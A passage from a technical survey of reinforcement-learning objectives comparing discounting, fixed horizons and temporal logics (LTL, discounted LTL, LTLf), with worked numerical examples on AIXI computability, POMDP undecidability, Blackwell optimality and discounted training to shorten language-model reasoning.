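so v = 5/7. The equation accounts for an unlimited number of attempts because the robot faces the same situation after every failed one.

In a larger MDP, each state s has an unknown v(s). The flag has v = 1, no v is negative, and for every action v(s) must be at least the average of v over the possible next states. The smallest numbers that satisfy these conditions are the success probabilities under the best policy, and linear programming finds them. They have to be the smallest because, for a state that the robot can never leave, the last condition reduces to v ≥ v, which any number satisfies, but the correct value is 0. A policy derived from these values must choose, among the actions that preserve v, one that also makes progress, because standing still never lowers the chance of eventual success.

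*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that linear programming constructs policies in polynomial time for many types of MDP whose states are listed explicitly. It credits Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis with a 1987 proof that deciding whether a good enough policy exists is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. But an explicit list of states can be very long, since a machine with 50 on–off switches has about 10¹⁵ states.

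This is consistent with the fact that no prefix settles F *goal*, because a planner with the full table knows every possible continuation and its probability, while an observer of one trajectory does not know what comes next. In the two-action environment, the planner needs to know only whether p is zero, which no fixed number of samples can establish.

### When the environment is itself hard to compute

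Discounting helps less when the agent cannot compute the probabilities of even the next few steps. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that some program can simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights as it observes what happens. It takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under these weights.

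No computer can run AIXI, but some uncomputable problems are harder than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI on a scale of this difficulty called the arithmetical hierarchy. At the bottom are computable problems, for which a program can print the correct answer and stop. Above them are questions such as whether a given program ever halts. As with F *goal*, a "yes" answer to such a question has a finite proof, but a "no" answer may not.

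A problem is limit computable if a program can print a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the correct answer or, for a number, converges to it. For the halting question, the program guesses "never halts" and changes its guess if it sees the other program halt. The final guess is always correct, but nobody can tell in general whether the current guess is the final one. Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical work, since a limit-computable agent can at least produce provisional answers that become correct given enough time. Whether a program prints output infinitely often is a harder question and is not limit computable.

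AIXI is not computable on any version of its definition. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. Then there is a computable environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and gives 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI includes this environment among its hypotheses, with some positive weight u. While AIXI follows its policy in this environment, it learns to expect rewards of 0, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards zero. The value it expects from deviating stays at least u. Deviating therefore eventually becomes better, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal. The same argument also applies with discounting or a fixed lifetime.

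With discounting, AIXI's original definition is not even limit computable for some choices of the programming language that determines the weights. Leike and Hutter trace this to two causes, one of which is ties. If two actions have equal values, no approximation of those values, however accurate, can prove that they are equal, so a rule that settles ties exactly is harder to compute than the values themselves. An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy avoids the problem by estimating both values and taking the action with the larger estimate. The estimates have to be accurate to within less than ε, because small losses at successive steps add up.

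The other cause is programs that produce observations for a while and then run forever without producing another. AIXI has to include them because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The original definition counts a reward only in histories that continue forever, so whether a reward at step 1 counts depends on whether the environment ever stops producing observations. Discounting shrinks the contribution of late rewards, but here a late event changes the contribution of an early reward, so the tail bound no longer applies.

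This definition also leads to odd choices. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and continues forever with no further rewards. The original definition assigns the first action a value of 0, so AIXI takes the tiny reward.

Their remedy is a definition of value they call recursive, which counts each reward when the agent receives it, weighted by the probability that the history gets that far. If rewards are never negative, a longer calculation can only add to the running total, so a program can approach the full sum from below. Dividing by the probability of the history so far, which a program can also approach from below, gives a limit-computable value. An ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon is then limit computable too.

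The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter prove to be sufficient.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | two levels above limit computable | one level above limit computable |
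| AIXI with discounting, recursive definition | one level above limit computable | limit computable |

The top row applies to both discounting and a fixed lifetime. With discounting, the agent plans up to an effective horizon, beyond which the remaining weight is less than ε/2 of the total. AIXI can cut off its planning in the same way, but it must still calculate the probabilities of the next few observations. Discounting does not limit how long it must wait for its hypotheses to produce these predictions, because a program that has printed nothing after a billion operations may still print a prediction for the next step.

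*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. In the paper's counterexample, the agent may claim a single reward at any time and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t, so claiming at step 10 gives 0.9 and claiming at step 100 gives 0.99. Without discounting, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. A discount factor of 0.99 restores an optimum. Claiming at step 10 and claiming at step 11 then tie for best, each worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.814.

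Wyeth and Hutter also reconsider what it means for a hypothesis to stop producing observations. Under the recursive definition, all reward ends at that point, as if the agent had died. They propose treating the missing observations as ignorance about what comes next, and valuing a policy by the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever.

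Otherwise, the two readings of silence can give different values. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action ends the environment with probability one half and otherwise gives 2. Step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If silence means death, with no further reward, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If silence is instead read as the worst possible continuation, and every possible reward is either 1 or 2, the reward after silence is 1 forever and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The choice of reading can therefore change which policy is better, even with the same discounting.

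Under the worst-case reading, a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the optimal value if the utility is continuous, never negative, and can itself be approached from below by a program. This is a computational advantage over a value that is only limit-computable, for which the program's guesses may move in either direction. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this advantage does not directly improve the result on ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability.

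### Partly observed environments

An agent may know all the transition probabilities but not which state it is in. For example, a robot may sense a wall but not know where it is on the floor. The usual model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which several states may produce the same observation, so the agent has to choose actions based on its whole history of observations.

Without a discount, the question that linear programming answered for a fully observed MDP becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this holds even if the agent observes nothing, so that a plan is just a list of actions. The proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic automata, which are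 machines with finitely many states that read a string of symbols and change state at random. The list of actions corresponds to the string, and the plan's probability of success corresponds to the automaton's probability of accepting the string.

The best success probability over plans of any length cannot, in general, be approximated either. A result of Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) implies that no algorithm can always distinguish a best success probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. A computer can still find lower bounds by calculating the best probability of success within H steps, since there are finitely many plans of that length for any H. These bounds rise towards the best probability with no step limit as H grows, but there is no general way to compute how much a longer plan might add.

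Discounting provides the missing upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best discounted value over an unlimited run is at least the best value over the first H steps and exceeds it by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). Computing the H-step value for a large enough H therefore approximates the optimum to within any chosen error, and the H-step plan is nearly optimal however it is continued. The same bound holds under partial observation.

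For bounded rewards and a fixed margin of error, the calculation just described is an algorithm for finding near-optimal solutions to the discounted problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* states that finding even these is undecidable, which cannot be correct under those conditions. Leike and Hutter's result for known environments leads to the same conclusion, since it covers POMDPs with known, computable probabilities.

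The algorithm can be too slow to be practical. With five actions and four possible observations, a three-step plan must specify an action at the start, after each of the four possible first observations, and after each of the sixteen possible pairs of first and second observations. That makes 21 choices, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁴ plans. A four-step plan has 85 choices, which gives more than 10⁵⁹ plans. Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast on every POMDP.

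### Approximating a value and comparing two values

Discounting does not make exact comparisons decidable in a POMDP. Suppose a designer wants to know whether the best discounted value V is greater than a threshold q. A computer can enclose V in an interval as short as desired. If V and q differ, the interval eventually excludes q, which settles the comparison. If they are equal, every interval contains q, so the calculation continues forever and the designer can never tell whether the two numbers are equal or just too close to distinguish at the current precision.

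In a fully observed MDP with rational probabilities, rewards and γ, another method can decide how the value compares with a rational threshold. The value solves a finite system of linear equations, so it is also rational, and a computer can compare two rational numbers exactly. In a POMDP, the agent's situation is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and a single run can pass through infinitely many distributions, so no such finite system is available in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no other method can decide the comparison for every POMDP, since their undecidability result also covers thresholds on discounted reward.

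Leike and Hutter's formal definition of a computable value requires a program that decides, for every fraction q, whether the value exceeds q. Cutting off the tail does not provide such a program, but it does approximate the value to any desired accuracy, which is enough for an ε-optimal policy.

A designer can get a yes-or-no answer by allowing a small tolerance in the threshold. Suppose a robot should have a discounted score of at least 0.99, and the designer computes the best achievable score to within 0.0005. If the estimate is 0.9895 or more, the true score is at least 0.989. If the estimate is lower, the true score is below 0.99. When the true score is between 0.989 and 0.99, the calculation may give either answer, and both are true. The calculation always finishes because it never has to establish that two numbers are exactly equal.

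## How discounting turns "eventually" into "as soon as possible"

With discounting, the score of a success depends on when it comes, which makes F *goal* computable from a prefix and learnable from samples. An agent that maximizes this score will give up some probability of success to arrive earlier, and how much it gives up depends on γ and the available routes.

### A quick gamble and a slow certainty

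Suppose the robot has two routes to the flag. The short route reaches the flag at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops the robot into a pit that it can never leave. The long route always reaches the flag at step 20. Judged by F *goal*, the long route is better, because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.9. The discounted values are 0.9γ for the short route and γ²⁰ for the long one, so the discounted agent takes the short route whenever

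γ¹⁹ < 0.9, that is, γ < 0.9945

With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.891 and the long one 0.818, so the agent accepts a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure to save 19 steps. If the long route takes 200 steps, the threshold above which the agent prefers it rises to γ = 0.99947, so even γ = 0.999 is too low.

The agent will accept any success probability above γᵏ to avoid a delay of k steps. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 199 steps, that threshold is 0.135, so the agent prefers a one-step route that succeeds one time in seven to a 200-step route that always succeeds.

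The gamble is sensible if γ describes a real risk. If the run has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, the long route succeeds only 82 per cent of the time. But if the designer chose γ only to make values computable, the long route carries no such risk, and the robot gives up a tenth of its successes to finish sooner, which the goal doesn't require.

Raising the reward for the flag doesn't help, because it multiplies the values of both routes by the same number. A penalty for falling into the pit can help. With a penalty of 1, the short route is worth 0.9γ − 0.1γ = 0.8γ, or 0.792 at γ = 0.99, and the agent takes the long route. But if the long route is closed and the short one succeeds with probability 0.4, the short route is worth 0.4γ − 0.6γ = −0.2γ. The agent then stands still forever, even though the short route is its only chance of reaching the flag. The right penalty depends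 on the probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start.

Discounting can make an agent prefer a route that is slower on average, so "as soon as possible" does not quite mean "in the shortest average time". Suppose two routes always succeed, but one always takes 60 steps and the other takes either 1 step or 199 steps with equal probability, an average of 100. With γ = 0.99, the steady route is worth 0.547 and the variable one 0.563, so the agent takes the variable route. Compared with arriving at step 60, arriving at step 1 adds more value than arriving at step 199 removes, because each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before. With γ = 0.999, the agent prefers the steady route.

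### No reward fixed in advance preserves the goal

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward can avoid these errors in every environment, even if the reward depends on everything the agent has done so far. The designer has to fix the rewards and γ before learning the transition probabilities, and for any choice of rewards and γ there are probabilities under which the best policy for the reward is not the best policy for reaching the goal.

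The environment has four states. In the starting state, the agent picks one of two actions and has no further choices. Action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step. The proof assumes that maximizing some reward always leads the agent to pick the right action, and derives a contradiction.

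1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. Now a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ never does, so the reward must give a₁ the higher discounted value, by some margin m.
2. By the tail bound, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most m/2.
3. Raise q from zero to a number so small that the agent almost always stays in the waiting state beyond step t. Its rewards up to step t are then almost always the same as before, and whatever comes later adds at most m/2. The value of a₂ is still below that of a₁. Yet a₂ now reaches the goal with probability 1, because a wait that ends with probability q at each step ends sooner or later.
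4. Lower p slightly below 1. If the change is small enough, a₁ keeps the higher discounted value, although it now sometimes fails and a₂ never does.

The loss in this construction may be tiny, since p can be very close to 1, but the loss can be large with the obvious reward of 1 on first reaching the goal. For γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the agent picks a₁ whenever p is above 0.50. For q = 0.001, which makes the average wait 1,000 steps, it picks a₁ whenever p is above 0.09.

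The proof uses discounting only in Step 2, where it needs a time after which events can barely change the objective's value. Every uniformly continuous objective has such a time, so the same argument applies to all of them, including those with a deadline. Uniform continuity lets an observer estimate the value from a finite prefix, but it also makes the agent undervalue a late success.

Alur and colleagues note that the proof also works for safety goals, after small changes. They also show that a long-run average of rewards avoids the problem for reaching a goal and for staying safe, but their construction does not work for goals that must recur forever. With a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, the expected long-run average equals the probability of success. But no prefix of a run limits its long-run average, so this objective is as hard to learn as F *goal*.

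### Discounted LTL

Some researchers want the preference for speed. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) consider the requirement that a system eventually answers every request. In ordinary LTL, a system that answers at once and one that answers after a very long wait both satisfy this requirement. They argue that a measure of quality should distinguish the two. Their logic gives every trajectory a score between 0 and 1 instead of a true-or-false verdict. The designer can choose any discounting function that strictly decreases towards 0 as the delay grows, such as λⁿ or 1/(n + 1). "Or" takes the larger of two scores, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts a score from 1.

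The logic has both the ordinary LTL operators and discounted ones, so a designer can favor speed in one part of a requirement and leave another part as a plain "eventually".

Almagor and colleagues use the logic to check finished systems. They score a system by its worst trajectory and give an algorithm that decides whether this score reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold makes the search finite. With λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, discounted F *p* requires *p* to hold within 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is 0.505 and 0.99⁶⁹ is just below 0.5. For geometric discounting, the problem is in the same complexity class as its counterpart for ordinary LTL. Adding an operator that averages two scores makes the problem undecidable.

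*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies discounted LTL to agents in an MDP. It discounts every temporal operator geometrically and scores a policy by the formula's average value over the policy's trajectories. As with the single operators of GLTL, F *p* is worth λⁿ if *p* first holds at step n, and G *q* is worth 1 − λⁿ if *q* first fails at step n. If an agent with the goal G *q* cannot avoid failure, it therefore tries to delay it.

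A combination of the two goals can produce behaviour that neither part suggests. Suppose a robot should guard a door and also deliver a parcel to the next room, which it cannot do without leaving the door. As an LTL goal, F *delivered* ∧ G *guarding* is impossible, and every policy scores 0. Under discounting, a robot that leaves and delivers at step k scores the smaller of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, delivering at step 10 scores 0.10, because the robot guarded the door so briefly, and delivering at step 200 scores 0.13, because the parcel came so late. The best moment is where the two numbers are equal:

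λᵏ = 1/2, so k = log_λ(0.5)

At λ = 0.99, the robot stands at the door for 69 steps and then abandons it to deliver the parcel, for a score of about 0.5. At λ = 0.999, it waits 693 steps. If the delivery takes 20 steps from the door, the robot leaves after about 60 steps at λ = 0.99.

A compromise may be better than paralysis, but the 69 steps come from λ alone, which the designer may have picked for other reasons. Under ordinary LTL, the designer can at least see from the score of 0 that the two demands conflict.

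When operators are nested, discounting can score a trajectory that violates the goal above one that meets it. The goal F G *up* requires a pendulum to swing up at some point and stay up forever. Under discounting, a stretch of m upright steps that starts at step n scores λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and a trajectory scores as much as its best stretch. With both factors at 0.99, a pendulum that swings up at step 100 and never falls meets the goal and scores 0.366. A pendulum that starts upright, falls after 46 steps and hangs down forever violates the goal but scores 0.370.

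Discounted LTL is learnable. Alur and colleagues show that if λ is the largest discount factor in a formula, two trajectories that agree for the first log_λ(ε) steps have scores at most ε apart, however deeply the operators are nested. The score is therefore uniformly continuous, so the general proof by Yang and colleagues applies.

Exactly optimal policies are harder to obtain, because they may need unlimited memory when a formula contains several discount factors. The example in the 2023 paper has three states that the agent passes through in order. It leaves the first at a random time. It then stays in the second for as long as it chooses and moves to the third, where it remains. The goal rewards an early and long stay in the second state and also an early arrival in the third. If the agent entered the second state after k₀ steps and stays there for k₁ steps, its score is the smaller of

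λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁)

where λ₁ is smaller than λ₂. Take λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99. The best stay is 69 steps if the agent left the first state at once, 127 steps if it waited there for 10, and 475 if it waited for 50. The agent therefore has to remember how long it waited. Since the wait can last any number of steps, no counter with a fixed maximum is large enough. If the two factors are equal, the wait multiplies both expressions by the same number, the best stay is always the same, and the agent can forget the wait.

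More generally, when all operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues turn the formula into a reward machine whose discounted reward equals the formula's score on every trajectory. Standard methods then give an optimal policy with finite memory.

| Objective | Memory an optimal policy needs | Can an algorithm find an optimal policy in a known MDP? | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | finite | yes | no, except for finitary goals |
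| Discounted LTL, one factor | finite | yes | yes |
| Discounted LTL, several factors | may be infinite | open question in 2023 | yes |

Because of the reward machine, the impossibility theorem from the 2021 paper also applies to discounted LTL. A discounted F *p* is a discounted reward fixed in advance, so in some environments its best policy is not the one most likely to reach *p*.

### A discount factor close enough to 1

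The impossibility theorem lets the transition probabilities vary after the designer has fixed γ. But if the designer starts with a particular finite MDP, every γ close enough to 1 preserves the highest probability of success. This is because every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors from some point up to 1, as David Blackwell proved in 1962. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

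A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that choose a single action based on the current state alone, and one of them is always optimal for discounted rewards. From a given starting state, each policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ. So across all pairs of policies and all starting states, there is a last value of γ below 1 where two policies' values cross, and beyond it the ranking of policies never changes. For the two routes to the flag, the last crossing is at 0.9945.

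Once γ is close enough to 1 that the ranking of policies no longer changes, the discounted version of F *goal* ranks them correctly. As γ approaches 1, each policy's value approaches its probability of success, so a policy that succeeds less often eventually ranks below one that succeeds more often. Among policies that succeed equally often, the one with the shortest average time to success ranks first. Discounting then only breaks ties and doesn't reduce the probability of success.

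How close is close enough? Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the point beyond which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They point out that earlier authors often confused it with the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The two can differ. In a simplified version of their example, one action pays 1 immediately and nothing later. Another pays 8/3 after one step and costs 16/9 after two, so it is worth

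(8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

This equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is less than 1 at every other γ. The first action is optimal at every γ, but a program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may return the other action, which is worse at every higher γ.

Raising γ until the policy stops changing is also an unreliable test. In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi give a four-state MDP whose best policy changes only at γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.91. They credit Richard Smallwood with the result that the number of changes is always finite. But Grand-Clément and Petrik construct environments in which the best policy alternates between two policies as γ rises, changing any finite number of times and at any chosen values of γ. A policy that is best at both 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be best at 0.999.

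Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough. They write the difference between two policies' values as a polynomial with integer coefficients, show that γ = 1 is one of its roots, and apply a theorem that limits how close two different roots can be. Their only assumption about the environment is that its probabilities and rewards are fractions with a known common denominator. The resulting gap between γ and 1 is extremely small. For four states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of at most 1, it is about 7 × 10⁻⁹². At that γ, an observer would have to watch about 6 × 10⁹¹ steps to bring the tail of a single event below 0.01.

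The formula has to cover the worst MDP of a given size, and most MDPs need a less extreme γ. Linear programming can handle even the extreme γ in polynomial time, because its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But a designer who knows all the transition probabilities does not need a discount.

A learner does not know the probabilities, and then the threshold is unknown too. Return to the four-state environment and let a₁ succeed with probability 0.9. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the agent picks the reliable action a₂ only if

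γ > 1 / (1 + q/9)

For q = 0.01 the threshold is 0.9989, and for q = 0.0001 it is 0.999989. Each tenfold reduction in q brings it about ten times closer to 1. A Blackwell discount factor exists for every q above zero, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. A designer who knows a minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities can choose a γ that lowers the chance of success very little. But the same knowledge would let a learner learn the LTL goal itself, as Perez and colleagues showed, so the designer has the least need of discounting in the case where Blackwell optimality best justifies it.

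### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use the preference for speed to shorten language models' reasoning. Models that reason step by step before answering often write far more than they need, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. The paper treats each token as one step and a correct final answer as the goal.

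If a correct answer ends at step τ, it scores γ^(τ − 1). For γ near 1 this is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1). Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. The average score J is then

J ≈ p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum length. As γ approaches 1, the term with L vanishes, leaving only p, so accuracy comes first and length decides only among equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove this ordering for every Blackwell-optimal policy, even when the set of available policies is restricted. They also prove that a Blackwell discount factor exists if that set is finite.

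The formula shows how much extra length a gain in accuracy can offset. Suppose one policy answers 91 per cent of questions correctly in 218 tokens on average, and another answers 90 per cent correctly in 170. By the approximation, the more accurate policy scores higher when γ is above about 0.9998.

In their experiments, they discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The models sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Another term in the objective keeps each update small. Without it, they warn, a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

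Four open models from 2024 were each trained with and without discounting. On GSM8K, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average answer from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. Across all twelve pairings of a model with a test set, answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in three pairings, with the largest drop, 1.2 percentage points, for Phi-4 on olympiad problems. It rose by about ten points for both models tested on the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, but the contest has only a few dozen questions, so much of the rise may be due to chance.

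They trained with several values of γ, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest answers. In some settings they also let the discounted models generate more answers during training, so that both versions trained on similar numbers of tokens. The results are good evidence that a harmless γ exists for these models and tasks, but they do not show how to find it before training, and the selection rule would have rejected any γ that lowered training accuracy.

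Ayoub and colleagues tried three discount factors on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, with 1 − γ between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lower values of γ, which discount more strongly, shortened the answers but sometimes reduced accuracy. They say this trade-off is expected because too strong a discount favours short answers over correct ones. But the discounts they used are too small to fit that explanation well. With answers of at most 1,536 tokens, even the strongest lowers the score of a correct answer by less than 0.08 per cent. A policy that maximized the discounted score would therefore lose less than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, so any larger loss has to come from the training process.

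The training algorithm, GRPO, may be the cause. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group. If all the answers are correct, their scores differ only because of their lengths, and dividing by the small spread turns these slight differences into strong pressure towards short answers. A discount factor may therefore cause problems during training even if it would not affect an optimal policy's success.

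### What impatience repairs

An agent with no preference for speed can also fail by putting off its goal forever. Suppose a robot's goal is to press a button eventually, and it can do so at any step. Pressing now guarantees success, but so does waiting one step and then pressing, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. The same is true at every later step. If the robot always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it never presses the button, even though it could have guaranteed success at any step.

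The planner that used linear programming needed an additional rule to avoid the same problem, but discounting avoids it automatically. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth γ, so each step of delay reduces the value, however close γ is to 1.

The problem takes a logical form when an agent relies on proofs about its own future behaviour. The agent may reason that it need not press the button because its later self will. If every later self reasons the same way, the agent never presses it. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains of trust. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and proves that the next theory is sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

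A nonstandard model contains the ordinary whole numbers and also extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model, the sentence "the button is pressed at some step" can be true because the button is pressed at one of these extra steps, after every step that could ever occur. So a proof that the button will eventually be pressed doesn't guarantee that anyone presses it. An agent that discounts has less reason to rely on a chain of trusted successors, since even a completely reliable successor would press the button one step later, for a lower score.

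Any γ below 1 breaks ties. The problem is harder when waiting makes the outcome strictly better, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example, where claiming the reward at step t yields a reward of 1 − 1/t. A tie-breaking rule can't help there because there are no ties. The choice of γ determines how long the agent waits and how large a reward it accepts. The best step to claim the reward is 10 or 11 when γ is 0.99, and 32 when γ is 0.999. It keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all γ near 1. Blackwell's theorem does not apply because the reward changes with time, which gives the environment infinitely many states.

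## What a fixed horizon changes

A fixed horizon H replaces "eventually" with "by step H". The agent has no preference for reaching the goal sooner within those H steps, so it avoids the short, risky route it preferred under discounting. With H = 100, the long route that always reaches the flag at step 20 scores 1 and the short one scores 0.9, so the agent takes the long one.

### The cliff at the deadline

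Suppose one route is certain to reach the flag at step 101, while another has a 1 per cent chance of reaching it by step 100 and otherwise ends in the pit. With H = 100, the certain route scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.01, so the agent takes the gamble and fails 99 times in 100. Under discounting with γ = 0.99, the certain route would score 0.36 and the gamble less than 0.01.

With a fixed horizon of 100 steps, reaching the flag at step 101 instead of step 100 reduces the score to 0, whereas discounting would reduce it by only 1 per cent. If every route to the flag takes more than 100 steps, all policies score 0, so the agent has no reason even to stay out of the pit.

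A deadline limits procrastination. A robot that should press a button can no longer put it off forever, but with H = 100 it may still wait until step 100. If each press works with probability 0.9, waiting that long reduces the value by a tenth, so the robot should start earlier. It can still wait until step 50 with almost no loss, because that leaves 51 attempts and the chance that all of them fail is 10⁻⁵¹.

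### Temporal logic on finite traces

For goals with several temporal operators, a final step can change the meaning. The usual logic for this setting is LTLf, which evaluates LTL formulas on a finite sequence of steps, called a finite trace. F *p* then means that *p* holds at some step up to the last one, and G *p* means that *p* holds at every step up to the last one.

In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that G F ("again and again") and F G ("from some point on, always") both reduce to "true at the last step" when a run is finite. G F *check* requires that every step have a check at that step or later. No step follows the last one, so a check has to happen there, and that check also satisfies the requirement for all earlier steps. F G *up* requires the pendulum to stay up from some step until the end, so it must be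 up at the last step, and being up at that step alone is enough.

With H = 100, a robot that runs a single health check at step 100 meets G F *check*, but one that runs a check every ten steps from step 1 to step 91 violates it. Similarly, a pendulum that hangs down for 99 steps and is upright at step 100 meets F G *up*, but one that stays up for 99 steps and then falls does not. Discounted LTL keeps more of the original meaning here. With both factors at 0.99, the pendulum that stays up for 99 steps scores 0.63, and the one that is upright only at step 100 scores about 0.004.

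Some combinations of "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) keep most of their meaning on a finite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi's example is G (*request* → F *answer*), which then means that an answer follows every request before the end. Even this goal changes near the last step, because a system that always answers one step after a request fails if a request arrives at step H. A designer can also replace "again and again" with "at least once in every ten steps", which keeps its meaning on a finite trace, but then someone has to choose the number.

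A newer logic, LTLf+, restores the lost goals by applying LTLf formulas to the prefixes of an infinite trajectory. A designer can require a formula to hold on some prefix, on every prefix, on infinitely many prefixes, or on all but finitely many. G F *check* becomes the requirement that infinitely many prefixes end with a check. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the first translation of every LTL formula into LTLf+. Most of the computation then uses automata that read finite sequences, which are easier to build and shrink than automata that read infinite ones. LTLf+ can express exactly the same goals as LTL, so it also brings back the goals that no prefix settles and no algorithm can PAC-learn.

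### End effects

An agent that plans up to step H ignores whatever its actions cause afterwards, including a catastrophe at step H + 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a two-state example. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. With ten steps in total, jumping at once gives 1 − 9 = −8. The best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump at the tenth, which gives 1 and leaves the agent in the trap.

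They saw the same pattern in a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward over 300 time steps. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which would have made it fall in a longer run.

Maintenance stops for the same reason. Suppose a machine earns 10 a day and will break down for good after five more days unless the agent pays 30 to service it, which keeps it running past the horizon. With n days left, and n at least 5, the agent earns a total of 10n − 30 if it services the machine and 50 if it doesn't, so it lets the machine break once fewer than eight days are left. Stocks run down too. For a simple model of saving and consumption, *Treating the Future Equally* shows that a longer planning horizon goes with more capital and less consumption at each moment.

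Energy planners meet this problem when they use computer programs to choose which power plants to build over several decades. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies and defines end effects as distortions that make choices more short-sighted as the end of the horizon approaches. Wind and solar plants cost more to build than gas turbines but less to run. Near the end of the horizon, the programs tend to select gas turbines because too few years remain to recover the higher cost of building wind and solar plants.

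Extending the horizon moves the distortion to later decisions. Operations researchers therefore look for a "decision horizon", the shortest horizon whose end no longer affects the first decision. For long-lived assets, the decision horizon can be too long to compute with.

### An agent needs to see the clock

In another example by Pardo and colleagues, the best way for a car stuck in a slow queue to reach an exit depends on the time remaining. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, causes a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing.

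Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5, so the car should overtake. With two steps left, it can stay in the queue now and overtake next time if necessary:

stay now: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

overtake now: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

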